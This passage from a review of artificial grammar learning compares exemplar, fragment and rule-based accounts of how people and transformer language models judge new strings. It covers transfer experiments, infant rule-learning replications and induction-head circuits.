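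The value of c determines how many stored strings matter. With c at 1, VXRRM supplies two-thirds of the total for VXRRR, and with c at 2 it supplies 87 per cent. A high c therefore comes close to Brooks's original proposal, in which the most similar stored string determines the judgement. Vokey and Brooks later suggested that a new string calls up many stored strings at once, which corresponds to a lower c.

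### Crossing resemblance with grammaticality

Resemblance and grammaticality usually go together. *Salience of item knowledge in learning artificial grammars* (Vokey and Brooks, 1992) separated them by using four kinds of test string: grammatical and close to a study string, grammatical and far from all of them, ungrammatical and close, and ungrammatical and far. Obeying the grammar and being close to a study string each made people more likely to accept a string.

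The relative influence of resemblance and grammaticality depends on the training. In one experiment from an early version of this work, resemblance explained 12 times as much of the variation in people's answers as grammaticality did. McAndrews and Moscovitch (1985), in *Rule-based and exemplar-based classification in artificial grammar learning*, suspected that the participants had seen too few strings too many times, which would encourage them to rely on individual strings. They therefore used twice as many strings with fewer repetitions. Their 30 students copied out 16 strings, presented as possible names for home computers, and said which they preferred. After learning that the names followed rules, the students tried to pick the rule-following string from each of 48 pairs.

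| Kind of test string | Example, for the study string VXRRR | Chosen as grammatical (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical, close | VXRRM | 56.8 |
| Grammatical, far | VXTVX | 49.3 |
| Ungrammatical, close | VXRRX | 51.3 |
| Ungrammatical, far | VXTVM | 42.6 |

On average, resemblance shifted the students' choices by about eight percentage points and grammaticality by about six, but few students may have used both. When McAndrews and Moscovitch divided the students into two groups after the experiment, one group chose grammatical strings 57 per cent of the time and hardly distinguished close strings from far ones. The other group chose close strings 57 per cent of the time and did slightly worse than chance on grammaticality. Grouping people by their answers exaggerates such contrasts, since some of each person's pattern is luck. Still, we can't conclude from the averages that any one learner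 combines both influences.

Vokey and Brooks also varied how well people got to know each string, using methods that ranged from standard memorisation to mnemonics. If precise memory narrows the range of strings that seem familiar, it should weaken the effect of resemblance. The early version of their work is consistent with this, because resemblance had its greatest advantage over grammaticality when people had only observed the strings and presumably knew each one least well. In the published experiments, the training methods again changed the effect of resemblance, but Dorken reports that the effect of grammaticality did not change in the opposite direction.

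That result counts against Reber and Allen's expectation that people would rely less on rules when training pushed them towards individual strings. It also counts against the breadth-of-transfer explanation, because knowing the strings better did not necessarily make people less able to generalise to new grammatical ones.

### The reply from fragments

Perruchet (1994) argued that neither effect requires people to remember whole strings or learn rules. If they remember some of the two- and three-letter fragments they studied, they will favour close strings over far ones and grammatical strings over ungrammatical ones, because the favoured strings share more fragments with the study strings.

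In McAndrews and Moscovitch's examples, the strings that most resemble VXRRR also share the most fragments with it. VXRRM has seven fragments, and five of them (VX, XR, RR, VXR and XRR) occur in VXRRR. The ungrammatical VXRRX shares the same five. VXTVX and VXTVM share only VX with VXRRR, though it appears twice in VXTVX. A student who preferred the first two strings might have been comparing them with VXRRR or might have found XRR familiar.

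Knowlton and Squire (1994), in *The information acquired during artificial grammar learning*, tested this by matching the close and far test strings on chunk strength, and the effect of resemblance disappeared. People with amnesia classified the strings as well as other participants did and showed the same pattern. In their 1996 article, Knowlton and Squire concluded only that whole-string resemblance does not play an "obligatory role" in these judgements, so people may still use it under some conditions.

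This is strong evidence against a learner who looks up the single most similar string, since such a learner should still have favoured the close strings. It is weaker evidence against a learner who adds up resemblance to every stored string. To give a far string the same chunk strength as a close one, the experimenter has to build it from fragments that were common in the study list. The far string may then moderately resemble many study strings, and those resemblances could add up to as much as one close match.

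Johnstone and Shanks's *Similarity Effects in Artificial Grammar Learning* tested the effects of whole-string resemblance and shared fragments in separate experiments, varying each independently of grammaticality. Whole-string resemblance did not affect the judgements of people who had memorised the training strings, but shared fragments did. Neither affected people who had tried to work out the rules. This evidence suggests that people who memorise strings judge new ones by shared fragments rather than by whole-string resemblance.

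In *Fragmentary knowledge and the processing-specific control of structural sensitivity*, Vokey and Brooks (1994) conceded to Perruchet that the grammaticality effect might not require people to pool information across whole strings, even during the test. But they maintained that people who succeed after the letters change must know something about relations between letters, perhaps by drawing an abstract analogy with a remembered string. They also objected that a fixed stock of fragments does not explain why their results depended on how people had studied the strings and how the test prompted them to remember. Perruchet could explain some of this if different ways of studying lead people to learn different fragments, but would then have to specify which ones.

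### What exemplar models can reproduce

Bailey and Pothos objected that researchers chose their measures of resemblance without checking whether they matched how similar things looked to people. They turned the strings from Knowlton and Squire's 1996 experiment into nested shapes, with a circle for V, a hexagon for X, and so on. Sixteen participants studied the shapes, classified new ones with 56 per cent accuracy, and then rated how similar pairs of shapes looked, on a scale from 1 to 9. Bailey and Pothos used these ratings to build a three-dimensional map that placed similar shapes close together, then used the distances between shapes in the generalised context model.

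Similarity alone explained 42 per cent of the variation in how often people accepted the different shapes, while grammaticality alone explained 10 per cent. Adding grammaticality to the similarity model raised the total only to 44 per cent, an improvement that could easily be due to chance. In a second experiment, angles between connected lines represented the letters. Similarity explained 55 per cent of the variation, but grammaticality also explained some of the variation that similarity did not. Bailey and Pothos could therefore explain people's judgements of the shapes without rules, but needed rules to explain their judgements of the lines, although both experiments used the same grammar.

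*The role of similarity in artificial grammar learning* (2000) extended this comparison of models. In this approach, the participants themselves determine what counts as similar, which is an advantage but also limits what we can learn from it about fragments. Two figures that share several parts will look alike, so a rating of overall similarity may already reflect the shared fragments. The model also has several adjustable constants, which the researchers fitted to the same judgements it was meant to explain.

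A stricter test is whether the same strings are hard for an exemplar model as for people. Dienes (1992), in *Connectionist and Memory-Array Models of Artificial Grammar Learning*, compared the answers of several models with those of 132 people who had judged the same 50 test strings. Different groups of people largely agreed about which strings were hard. Neither of the two exemplar models passed all of his tests. The only kind of model that did was a network that learns to predict each letter of a string from all the others. He described this kind of network as acquiring incomplete but representative rules.

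One of the exemplar models that Dienes had tested was MINERVA 2, a general model of human memory by Douglas Hintzman. Jamieson and Mewhort returned to it in 2009 with a different way of coding the strings. Their version works as follows:

1. Each letter is a list of random numbers, and a string is the lists for its letters laid end to end. The model stores every study string separately, losing some of the numbers along the way.
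2. A test string activates all the stored strings at once. The activation is the similarity raised to an odd power, such as the cube, so a stored string with a similarity of 0.8 gets an activation of 0.51 and one with a similarity of 0.4 gets only 0.06.
3. The model multiplies each stored string by its activation and adds up the results. This sum is called the echo.
4. The more closely the echo matches the test string, the more grammatical the model judges the string to be.

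A grammatical string tends to get a good echo from the model because the stored strings together have the right letters in the right places. The model does not look for rules or count pairs of letters, yet it reproduced people's performance in three new experiments and three classic ones. When it loses more of what it stores, its recognition of particular strings suffers more than its classification of new ones. An exemplar account can therefore explain why people with amnesia classify strings normally despite their poor memories.

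The 2009 version fitted some other experiments poorly, partly because it ties every letter to a fixed position. In Knowlton and Squire's 1996 materials, the ungrammatical strings tend to be more similar to the stored strings by the model's measure, yet people preferred the grammatical ones. The model also stores RGBRGBPY as one row of eight letters, whereas people tend to break such a string into pieces like RGB, RGB and PY. In 2011 Jamieson and Mewhort changed the coding so that each stored string is a sum of its letters, pairs, triples and longer pieces, and the revised model fitted results that the first version could not.

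### Telling the two learners apart

An exemplar model that stores strings as sums of their pieces may be impossible to distinguish from a fragment model. In the discussion of chunk strength, the invented study list was XXVT, XXVJ, XVXJ and VXJJ, and a fragment learner's counts for the test string XXVXJ came to 14. An exemplar learner could instead compare XXVXJ with one stored string at a time and count the fragments they share. Its counts would be 3, 3, 5 and 3, which also add up to 14. The totals will agree for any list, because both learners add up the same matches in a different order. If an exemplar learner works this way, the two cannot be told apart from their judgements.

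The two come apart if the exemplar learner gives extra weight to matches that come from the same stored string. The exponential in the generalised context model and the odd power in MINERVA 2 both do this. Suppose that someone has studied just BDFGHJ and KLMNPR, and now sees two new strings:

| Test string | Fragments seen in study | Letters that differ from BDFGHJ | Letters that differ from KLMNPR | Summed similarity (c = 1) |
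|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDFSHJ | 4 of 9 | 1 | 6 | 0.370 |
| BDFSPR | 4 of 9 | 3 | 4 | 0.068 |

The familiar fragments are equally common and appear in the same positions as in study, so a fragment learner has no reason to prefer either string, but an exemplar learner should strongly prefer BDFSHJ. In the reverse comparison, BDFSHJ and BDFGHS each differ from BDFGHJ by one letter, but the first keeps four of its nine familiar fragments and the second keeps seven. A learner who counts differing letters should treat them alike, while a fragment learner should prefer BDFGHS.

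Such tests assume that fragments are short. A learner who had stored the longer pattern "BDF, any letter, HJ" would also favour BDFSHJ. Once a competitive chunking learner has built a chunk that covers a whole string, that fragment is an exemplar. Brooks's later research also blurs the distinction between fragments and exemplars. Hannah describes experiments with Brooks in which people classified imaginary animals partly by how closely a single feature, such as a curly tail, matched one they had seen before.

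Brooks's 1978 design offers another way to tell the learners apart, because participants learned of the categories only after studying the strings. Someone who had kept only a running tally of fragments could not have divided it between the New World and the Old World afterwards. The design therefore rules out the tally but not every use of fragments, since participants could still have made the division if they had linked individual fragments to the words paired with the strings.

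The same trick would reveal little about a language model, because its examples are still in the prompt when it learns what the categories are, so it can count their phrases or compare whole cases then. The shop would learn more from a request that matches an earlier refunded one in nearly every detail but includes a phrase found mostly in refused requests. An assistant that goes by the closest case should grant the refund, and one that goes by phrases should refuse it. If the request also resembles a refused case as a whole, both will refuse, and the answer won't show which method the assistant used.

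## Judging new cases by an abstract rule

If an experimenter replaces every letter between study and test, a learner who has stored only fragments or whole strings seems to have no knowledge that still applies, because both consist of particular letters. A learner who has grasped an abstract rule can still use it. Arthur Reber tried this in 1969. His participants memorised several sets of strings from one finite-state grammar, and each set made the next one easier. He then gave them strings from either the same grammar in new letters or a new grammar. According to Tunney's *Artificial Grammar Learning and the Transfer of Sequential Dependencies* (1999), participants kept their advantage when the letters changed but lost it when the grammar changed.

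Later experimenters more often asked people to sort strings written in new letters, as Knowlton and Squire did with their amnesic patients. The argument they drew from such results runs as follows:

1. People who have studied strings in one set of letters do better than chance on strings in another set, and they do so because of what they studied.
2. Knowledge of particular letters and their neighbours is useless once the letters have changed.
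3. While studying, people must therefore have learned something about the grammar that does not depend on its letters.

Critics have attacked both premises, and have also pointed out that the conclusion would not follow even if both were true.

### How much people transfer

Redington and Chater (1996), in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning*, put the typical score after a change of letters at 55 to 60 per cent. That would be modest evidence even if guessing always gave 50 per cent, but untrained people scored 56 and 57 per cent in two experiments with unchanged letters. Don Dulany, who ran one of the experiments, suspected that strings such as MTV had helped, because his participants knew the television channel and the string happened to be grammatical.

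Untrained people can also learn during the test itself. In the standard set of 50 test strings, which many experimenters have reused, every grammatical string begins with M or V, while eight of the 25 ungrammatical ones do not. Someone who noticed that most strings began with one of two letters, and rejected the others, would get 33 right, or 66 per cent. This strategy requires no training and works equally well when the strings use new letters. A second, very small clue does carry over from training. No grammatical string in the set begins with a doubled letter, but four of the ungrammatical ones do, so a person who knew only this could score 58 per cent.

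Few early experiments included the comparison groups needed to settle the question, but Redington and Chater found several later ones that did. Altmann, Dienes and Goode (1995) switched between letters and musical tones, assigning one tone to each letter. The figures are percentages of correct judgements.

| Change between study and test | Trained on the grammar | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
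| Letters to tones (Altmann and colleagues) | 56 | 49 |
| Tones to letters (Altmann and colleagues) | 54 | 50 |
| One letter set to another (St. John and Shanks) | 59 | 51 |
| One letter set to another (Morrison) | 60 | 47 |

Redington and Chater concluded that transfer is probably real. It is also fragile. Tunney twice failed to obtain it, although he replicated one of Altmann's experiments between those failures.

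### Analogy with a remembered string

Brooks and Vokey accepted in 1991 that people transfer what they learn to new letters, but denied that this requires knowing anything general about the grammar. Suppose someone has memorised MTVVVM and now sees BDCCCB. The two strings share no letters, but in each one the first and last letters match, and the three letters before the last are identical. Numbering each string's letters in order of first appearance gives 1-2-3-3-3-1 for both. The new string can therefore remind the person of the old one, and the person accepts it. Brooks and Vokey called this abstract analogy.

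The person does abstract something here, but only at the test and only from one remembered string. Nothing in memory beforehand describes the grammar. As evidence, Brooks and Vokey found that people favoured test strings that resembled a particular study string. But their participants scored only 56 per cent when the strings used new letters, and the experiment had no untrained group, so Redington and Chater did not consider it a satisfactory demonstration of transfer.

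### Translating fragments into new letters

Redington and Chater then disputed the premise that fragments are useless once the letters have changed, arguing that a learner can translate them. Suppose that someone remembers only that study strings began with MS, MV or VX, and then sees three test strings, JDHBHF, BFHHHH and JBHFJ. As a first letter, J is followed by both D and B. Only M had two successors at the start of study strings, so J stands for M. B follows J and can also begin a string, which was true only of V, so B stands for V. F follows an opening B, so it must be X, and D must be S. That leaves H for R. The learner can now read JBHFJ as MVRXM and judge it by familiar fragments. The deduction assumes that all three strings begin legally, but the learner would discover a mistake on seeing further strings.

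This method needs several strings that share one substitution. Some experimenters instead choose new letters for every test string, so that a translation worked out on one string does not help with the next. Redington and Chater built a family of very simple computer models to show that fragments could be enough even then. One model might store all the trigrams in the study list and accept a new string if some one-to-one replacement of letters would turn every trigram in it into a stored one. For example, if a model stores pairs instead, and its pairs are VX and XV, it accepts BFBF because the string could be VXVX. It rejects BFFB because no replacement can turn FF into a stored pair.

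They ran the models on the strings from published experiments. The trigram models came in four versions, which differed in whether they also marked the beginnings and ends of strings. The last column shows a model that stores every study string and accepts a new one only if its whole pattern of repeats matches that of a stored string. All figures are percentages correct after the symbols were changed.

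| Source of the strings | People | Trigram models | Whole-string model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks and Vokey | 56 | 62–69 | 52 |
| Whittlesea and Dorken, fifth experiment | 53 | 51–67 | 50 |
| St. John and Shanks | 59 | 68–72 | 48 |
| Altmann and colleagues, first experiment | 55 | 52–66 | 48 |
| Altmann and colleagues, third experiment | 58 | 61–70 | 69 |
| Altmann and colleagues, fourth experiment | 65 | 58–59 | 61 |

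Trigram models can match or beat people on most of these materials. Models that use only pairs often score at chance, because too many replacements fit the pairs. In the last row, however, people outscored all the models. Redington and Chater partly explained this by noting that people in that experiment met a single fixed substitution, whereas the models started afresh with every string. A trigram model that had found the right substitution could have scored up to 83 per cent.

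These models transfer without having stored anything abstract, so successful transfer does not show that a person has. This holds even if people don't work like the models, which store every trigram and try every replacement (120 of them with five letters). Under the strict definition, the models do use an abstract relation, because they require equal letters to stay equal and different letters to stay different. However, they apply that relation during the test, and it is not specific to the grammar.

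To find out whether people abstract while they study, Redington and Chater considered asking participants to describe their abstract knowledge. But participants might work out the description only when asked, so Redington and Chater thought tests that do not prompt people to look for rules were more promising.

### Repeated and unrepeated symbols

Analogy depends on repeated letters. A string with no repeated letters, such as PQR, has the same pattern as any other string of three different letters, so a learner cannot tell from that string alone whether it is grammatical. The learner could still judge it by comparing several strings. If most study strings began with D and most test strings begin with P, P probably stands for D, and a string that begins with R may be ungrammatical.

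Tunney used this difference to derive distinct predictions from the competing theories. If people compare each new string with remembered ones, they should transfer only relations between repeated symbols. If they have learned the grammar's rules, they should also transfer relations between symbols that do not repeat, once they have worked out across several strings which new symbol corresponds to which old one. In 17 experiments, he found that people can transfer both kinds of relation, but not equally well.

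In one experiment he used no illegal repeats, and people still transferred because they noticed illegal first symbols. When he held both the first symbols and the pattern of repeats constant, transfer disappeared. In later experiments, people could transfer more complex relations between unrepeated symbols, and a suitable task during study made this easier. But they did not learn these relations if the language also contained repeats. Noise in the training material stopped people from transferring relations between unrepeated symbols, though they still learned those relations in the original vocabulary. It did not affect their use of repeats.

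These results support Reber's side because analogy with a single string cannot explain them. They also show that people's knowledge of the grammar is limited, since they most readily transfer where symbols repeat and which symbol comes first, and a grammar contains much more than that.

Wu, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Two types of motifs enhance human recall and generalization of long sequences*, came closer to the kind of test that Redington and Chater wanted, because they asked people only to remember. In the first experiment, 135 participants saw sequences of 12 colours, split into three groups of four, and reproduced them on a keyboard. Two groups of participants each trained on sequences that shared a different pattern of repeats, such as XYYX, which describes both ACCA and BEEB. A control group trained on random sequences. All participants then recalled sequences that nobody had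 seen in training. Compared with the control group, participants who had trained on a pattern were better at recalling new sequences that followed it.

In a second experiment, with 120 participants, one position in each group of four could hold any of three colours while the others stayed fixed. Training on this arrangement also helped participants with new sequences. Only the first experiment concerns an abstract rule in the strict sense, because the second ties the rule to particular colours. But the second does make three colours interchangeable in one position, and a competitive chunking learner cannot represent that kind of equivalence. Wu and colleagues propose a model that can. If A can lead to B, C or E, and each of these leads to F, the model creates a variable that covers all three.

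They attribute the benefit to a saving in memory. Telling apart three equally likely sequences, ACCC, BDDD and FEEE, takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. A learner who describes all three as XYYY needs no bits to say which pattern occurred. The calculation slightly overstates the benefit of abstraction, because a person reproducing the sequence must still remember which two colours filled the pattern.

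### Seven-month-old infants

In 1999 Gary Marcus and three colleagues tested seven-month-old infants, who have had far less practice than adults at spotting repeats. For two minutes, each infant heard three-syllable sentences that followed one pattern, either ABA ("ga ti ga", "li na li") or ABB ("ga ti ti", "li na na"). The infants then heard sentences made entirely of new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". The researchers measured how long each infant looked towards a flashing light while a sentence played beside it.

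The researchers tested 16 infants in each of three experiments. In the second, they chose the syllables so that infants could not succeed by tracking features of the consonants, such as voicing. In the third, they compared AAB with ABB, so that both patterns contained an immediate repeat.

| Patterns | Looking time, familiar pattern (seconds) | Looking time, other pattern (seconds) | Infants who looked longer at the other pattern |
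|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 | 9.0 | 15 of 16 |
| ABA and ABB, controlled syllables | 5.6 | 7.35 | 15 of 16 |
| AAB and ABB | 6.4 | 8.5 | 16 of 16 |

All the test syllables were new, so the infants could not tell the sentences apart by how often one syllable had followed another in training. Marcus and his colleagues also reported that a simple recurrent network failed the task because it learned about each syllable separately. They concluded that infants extract algebraic rules, meaning relations between placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third".

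Neural-network modellers replied that the failure was specific to that network. Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman trained a network to detect whether successive syllables were the same, and it then generalised to new syllables. Marcus objected that this training had supplied the crucial relation from outside. *Artificial grammar learning by infants* argued for a perceptual explanation, in which infants pay more attention to sounds that fit their recent experience badly and need no rules to do so. It reported successful simulations with an auto-associator, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

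Other psychologists granted that infants detect repeats but doubted that they can learn rules in general. A detector for immediate repetition can tell ABB from ABA, and it can tell AAB from ABB if it also registers whether the repeat comes at the beginning or the end. Endress, Dehaene-Lambertz and Mehler (2007) found evidence for this view in adults, who easily learned tone patterns defined by repeats but did poorly on patterns defined by relative pitch, such as low-high-middle. Both kinds of pattern are relations between positions, so a general rule learner should find them about equally easy. A repetition detector still meets the strict definition of an abstract rule, since it works for any syllables, but it covers only one relation.

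The infant result has since become doubtful. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories with the original recorded syllables and procedure. The infants looked at the familiar pattern for 6.52 seconds on average and at the other for 6.60 seconds, and none of the laboratories found a difference close to the original one. The data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. The infants also showed no clear sign of a general preference for repeats. The replication had flaws, including one laboratory's failure to randomise the order of the test sentences. The infants were also mostly used to Dutch, while the syllables were synthetic English.

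*ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambașu and colleagues, 2025) tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months in 30 laboratories, with new syllables and several procedures. It found strong evidence against a rule-learning effect, and age made no significant difference. *Brief Report* followed 86 of those infants over six months and also found no evidence of rule learning.

Infants in these studies did not reliably look longer at the new pattern, but they may still be able to learn the rule. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, warn that the methods of infant research have limits that larger samples cannot overcome. An earlier analysis of 63 rule-learning experiments did find an overall effect, though with signs that unsuccessful experiments had gone unpublished. The 1999 experiments no longer support the claim that every infant can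 abstract a rule like this after two minutes of listening, but the evidence from adults does not depend on them.

### Biconditional grammars

A biconditional grammar makes short fragments uninformative without changing the letters. Mathews and colleagues used one in 1989 that paired its six letters, D with F, G with L, and K with X. Each string has eight letters, and the last four must be the partners of the first four, in the same order.

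A grammatical string consists of any four letters followed by their partners in the same order. G pairs with L, D with F and X with K, so the letters GDXL give the string GDXLLFKG. Changing the last letter to D gives GDXLLFKD, which is ungrammatical because the L in fourth position needs a G in eighth.

Now consider a learner who has studied only two grammatical strings, GDXLLFKG and GDXFLFKD. The ungrammatical string GDXLLFKD differs from each of them by only one letter, and every run of two, three or four letters in it appears in the same position in at least one of them. A learner who judged by either familiar fragments or resemblance would therefore tend to accept it.

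Across the whole grammar, partners are always four places apart, so a run of four letters never contains two that constrain each other. Any such run can occur in some grammatical string, and only a run of five or more can contain a violation. The grammar allows 6⁴, or 1,296, strings, and an experimenter can choose among them so that grammatical and ungrammatical test strings have equally familiar fragments. The experimenter still has to do this because a short study list will leave out some fragments by accident.

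A learner could succeed on such a test without having an abstract rule in the strict sense. It could memorise that G in first position goes with L in fifth, and so on for six letters in each of four positions. Those 24 facts, which are fragments with gaps in them, would be enough for a perfect score but would not help with new letters. A biconditional grammar still rules out much more than an ordinary grammar does, because it excludes short runs of adjacent letters and whole-string resemblance as explanations for success.

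### Memorising strings and correcting them

Mathews and colleagues also devised two ways for people to study the strings. In the match task, people hold a string in memory and then pick it out from similar ones. In the edit task, they see a string that contains errors, mark the letters they think are wrong, and then see the correct string. People doing the edit task know there are rules and test guesses about them.

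In 1997, Shanks, Johnstone and Staggs compared the two kinds of training in *Abstraction processes in artificial grammar learning*. With the biconditional grammar, people who had memorised strings could not tell new grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones, but people who had looked for the rules could. Johnstone and Shanks followed this up with the experiments described earlier, in which both groups trained on the same strings and judged the same test strings.

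| Influence on judgements | Memorised the strings | Edited the strings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the string was grammatical | No | Yes |
| Resemblance to a whole study string | No | No |
| Fragments shared with study strings | Yes | No |

*Abstractionist and processing accounts of implicit learning* (2001) reports a longer series of experiments by the same researchers. Memorisers again relied on fragments, which left them at chance, about 50 per cent. Editors who had discovered the rule classified the strings almost perfectly, and no finite-state experiment described so far produced scores like that. The comparison is somewhat unfair because it includes all the memorisers but leaves out the editors who never found the rule, although the pattern in the table concerns whole groups.

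These results are evidence against the idea that people absorb rules automatically, because the memorisers had all the information they needed to learn the rule but kept only fragments, which were useless on this test. They are equally strong evidence against the view that people only ever use fragments, because the editors had seen the same fragments and ignored them. What people do with the strings during training affects whether they later use rules or fragments.

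It is less clear which part of the editing task makes the difference. Editors had a reason to look for rules, but unlike memorisers, they also saw errors and received corrections. Studying strings marked as wrong did not help people in the experiment by Dienes and colleagues, so seeing errors is probably not enough by itself, though feedback on one's own guesses might be. Either way, a person can learn different things from the same list depending on whether they are told to learn the examples or to find what is wrong with them.

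### Whether experiments can separate rules from similarity

Chater returned to the subject in 1998 with Ulrike Hahn in *Similarity and rules*, which asked whether the two are really distinct and whether experiments can tell them apart. They answered the first question with a definition. Both processes match a new item against something stored, but a rule is more general than the item and applies only if the item fully meets its conditions. Similarity compares items described in equal detail and allows partial matches. On this definition, "no refunds on final-sale items after delivery" either applies to a kettle or does not, whereas a request can be more or less like last week's request about a toaster.

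They were less confident about the experiments. Many results that psychologists had taken as proof of one process were also compatible with the other, and they thought only converging lines of evidence could be persuasive. Redington and Chater had made a related point about memory, citing Lawrence Barsalou's argument that stored examples and stored abstractions may, under certain restrictions, be impossible to distinguish.

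A learner that only compares examples can sort the strings of the biconditional grammar as well as someone who knows the rule, depending on how it describes them. Suppose it describes each string by four yes-or-no features: whether the fifth letter is the partner of the first, whether the sixth is the partner of the second, and so on. Every grammatical string then has four yeses, so a new one matches every stored string exactly, while a string with one violation differs from each of them by one feature. Under the exponential formula from the generalised context model, with c set to 1, each stored string contributes a similarity of 1 to the grammatical string and 0.37 to the string with the violation.

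People can also use both a rule and resemblance to familiar examples when judging a single item. Allen and Brooks found in 1991 that participants who had been given a simple rule for classifying imaginary animals, and had practised it, still made more mistakes on new animals that looked like familiar ones from the wrong category.

Smith, Patalano and Jonides (1998), in *Alternative strategies of categorization*, reported brain imaging evidence that different circuits were involved when people classified the same items by a rule and by comparison with remembered examples. This is hard to explain if both methods rely on a single process, though some of the difference could reflect how much effort each method takes.

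A stronger reply is that the comparison-based learner succeeds only because its description of the strings already contains the rule. Picking out partners four places apart and ignoring everything else about the letters is the abstraction whose existence was in dispute. To explain both groups in Johnstone and Shanks's experiments by similarity, a theorist must say that memorisers compared strings by fragments and editors compared them by partners. That account differs from the rule account mainly in name, and makes the same predictions about which strings each group will accept.

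Experiments therefore cannot settle whether a learner "has a rule" independently of how it represents the cases, but they can show which properties of a case determine its verdict. That is most of what matters to the shop. If its assistant changes its answer when a return passes the thirty-day limit, but not when the item is a raincoat instead of a kettle or the customer uses a phrase from a refused request, the shop can rely on it for such cases. This is true whether the assistant applies a rule or makes a very selective comparison.

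## How a transformer copies, counts and abstracts within its prompt

Psychologists have to infer what a person has stored from the strings the person accepts. With a language model, researchers can also read the numbers inside the network as it processes a prompt, change some of them and see whether the answer changes. In this way they have identified several circuits, small groups of components that carry out an operation together. Some copy or count fragments of the prompt, and others come closer to applying an abstract rule.

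Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates these lists in a series of layers. A layer typically contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in the prompt to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes the list at each position separately. At every position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. It scores each available position by how well its key matches the current query, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

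weight = e^(score) ÷ (sum of e^(score) over all available positions)

Scores of 3, 0 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head averages the values using these weights and adds the result to the list at the current position, where later layers can use it. Researchers say a head "attends to" the positions with large weights. Training fixes how a head computes its queries, keys and values, but the positions it attends to depend on the prompt.

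Researchers intervene on a model to test whether it uses the information a head retrieves, since attention patterns show only where the head attends. In an ablation, they replace a component's output with zeros or with its average. If the model then fails at a task, it needed that component. In activation patching, they record a component's output on one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. If the answer changes as they predicted, the output carried the information they thought it did.

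### Copying and counting tokens

Suppose a prompt contains VXRT and later ends in V. Two heads working in sequence can predict X:

1. A head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity. The list at X now records that V came before it.
2. A head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends from the final V to any position that records a preceding V. It finds X there and raises the probability of X.

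*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues, reported ablations showing that small transformers without MLPs need induction heads for in-context learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, notes that a previous-token head and an induction head are enough to produce copying in a two-layer model, but that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes ablations in eight small open models. Removing the strongest induction head impaired copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage, so the head is only part of the mechanism.

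If V has occurred several times, the head can divide its attention among all the tokens that followed it. With equal weights, it predicts from counts:

P(next token is b, given that the current token is a) = N(ab) ÷ N(a)

N(ab) is the number of times b has followed a in the prompt, and N(a) is the number of times any token has followed a. The study list that illustrated chunk strength was XXVT, XXVJ, XVXJ and VXJJ. If a new string begins VX, the current letter is X. In the list, the letter after X is V three times, X twice and J twice, so the head gives V a probability of 3/7 (43 per cent) and X and J 2/7 (29 per cent) each. An n-gram head matches a longer context. One that matches two letters predicts J with certainty, because J came next both times VX occurred in the list.

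Such a head learns fragments by tracking transitional probabilities. It applies the same procedure to any tokens, but if an experimenter changed the letters, it would have no counts for the new ones.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that the circuit can also use partial matches. In the simplest case, it weights each earlier context by e^(β × m), where m is the number of tokens that match the current context and β reflects how selective the attention is. In the example, setting β to 1 and counting only contexts within a single string gives J 69 per cent of the weight and V 22 per cent. V gets a share because it twice followed XX, which has the same second letter as VX. With β at 3, J rises to 95 per cent. The researchers also trained transformers on artificial sequences, and these developed the predicted attention patterns.

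This weighting has the same form as the exponential in the generalised context model, but it applies to short contexts instead of whole strings. The same circuit can therefore be a fragment learner or an exemplar learner, depending on its settings, which is another reason the two learners' judgements are hard to tell apart.

### A transformer in Reber's experiment

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, gave transformers a task close to Reber's. They generated random finite-state grammars with 4 to 12 states, not counting the start state, and 4 to 18 symbols. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings from one grammar, and the model had to predict each symbol from the ones before it. The test grammars had not appeared in training, so the model had to learn each one from the prompt.

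In an eight-layer model with one head per layer, two early heads attended to the preceding token. A later head attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the latest two tokens, as an n-gram head should. It did not favour symbols produced from the same state of the grammar, which one might expect it to do if the model were reconstructing the network.

The researchers also compared the predictions of a 12-layer transformer with those of simpler methods, using total variation distance. This distance is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

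| Method | Distance from the transformer's predictions |
|---|---|
| Small network given only one-, two- and three-symbol statistics | 0.16 |
| Counts of three-symbol fragments | 0.21 |
| Algorithm that tries to infer the grammar | 0.31 |
| True probabilities under the grammar | 0.36 |

The transformer therefore behaved more like a fragment counter than like a learner who had worked out the network. However, the researchers could tell from its internal numbers whether two positions in a string came from the same state, and could do so better than with other kinds of neural network. The model may not have used this information. All of this evidence comes from observing attention, decoding internal numbers and comparing outputs in small transformers trained only on such strings, without intervening in the models. Fragment counting may also help with ordinary text, because adding ready-made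 n-gram heads to models with 340 million parameters improved their predictions of it.

### Recognising a familiar source

A model can also use the prompt to work out which of several things it already knows applies. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied this in two-layer transformers trained on Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, so a single table describes the whole process. Here each table covered ten symbols. The researchers drew a fixed number of tables at random, trained a model on sequences from them, and then tested it on sequences from both old and new tables. They found four strategies:

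| Strategy | What the model takes from the prompt | What it predicts from |
|---|---|---|
| Generalising, one symbol | How often each symbol occurs | Those frequencies |
| Generalising, two symbols | How often each symbol follows the current one | Those counts |
| Memorising, one symbol | How often each symbol occurs, to identify the table | The table stored in its weights |
| Memorising, two symbols | How often each pair occurs, to identify the table | The table stored in its weights |

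"Memorising" here means storing the tables, rather than storing strings, as Brooks's participants did, or reciting training text. The model can predict a sequence it has never seen if the sequence comes from a table it has stored. It needs less of the sequence to do this than it would to estimate the probabilities afresh, but it fails when the table is new.

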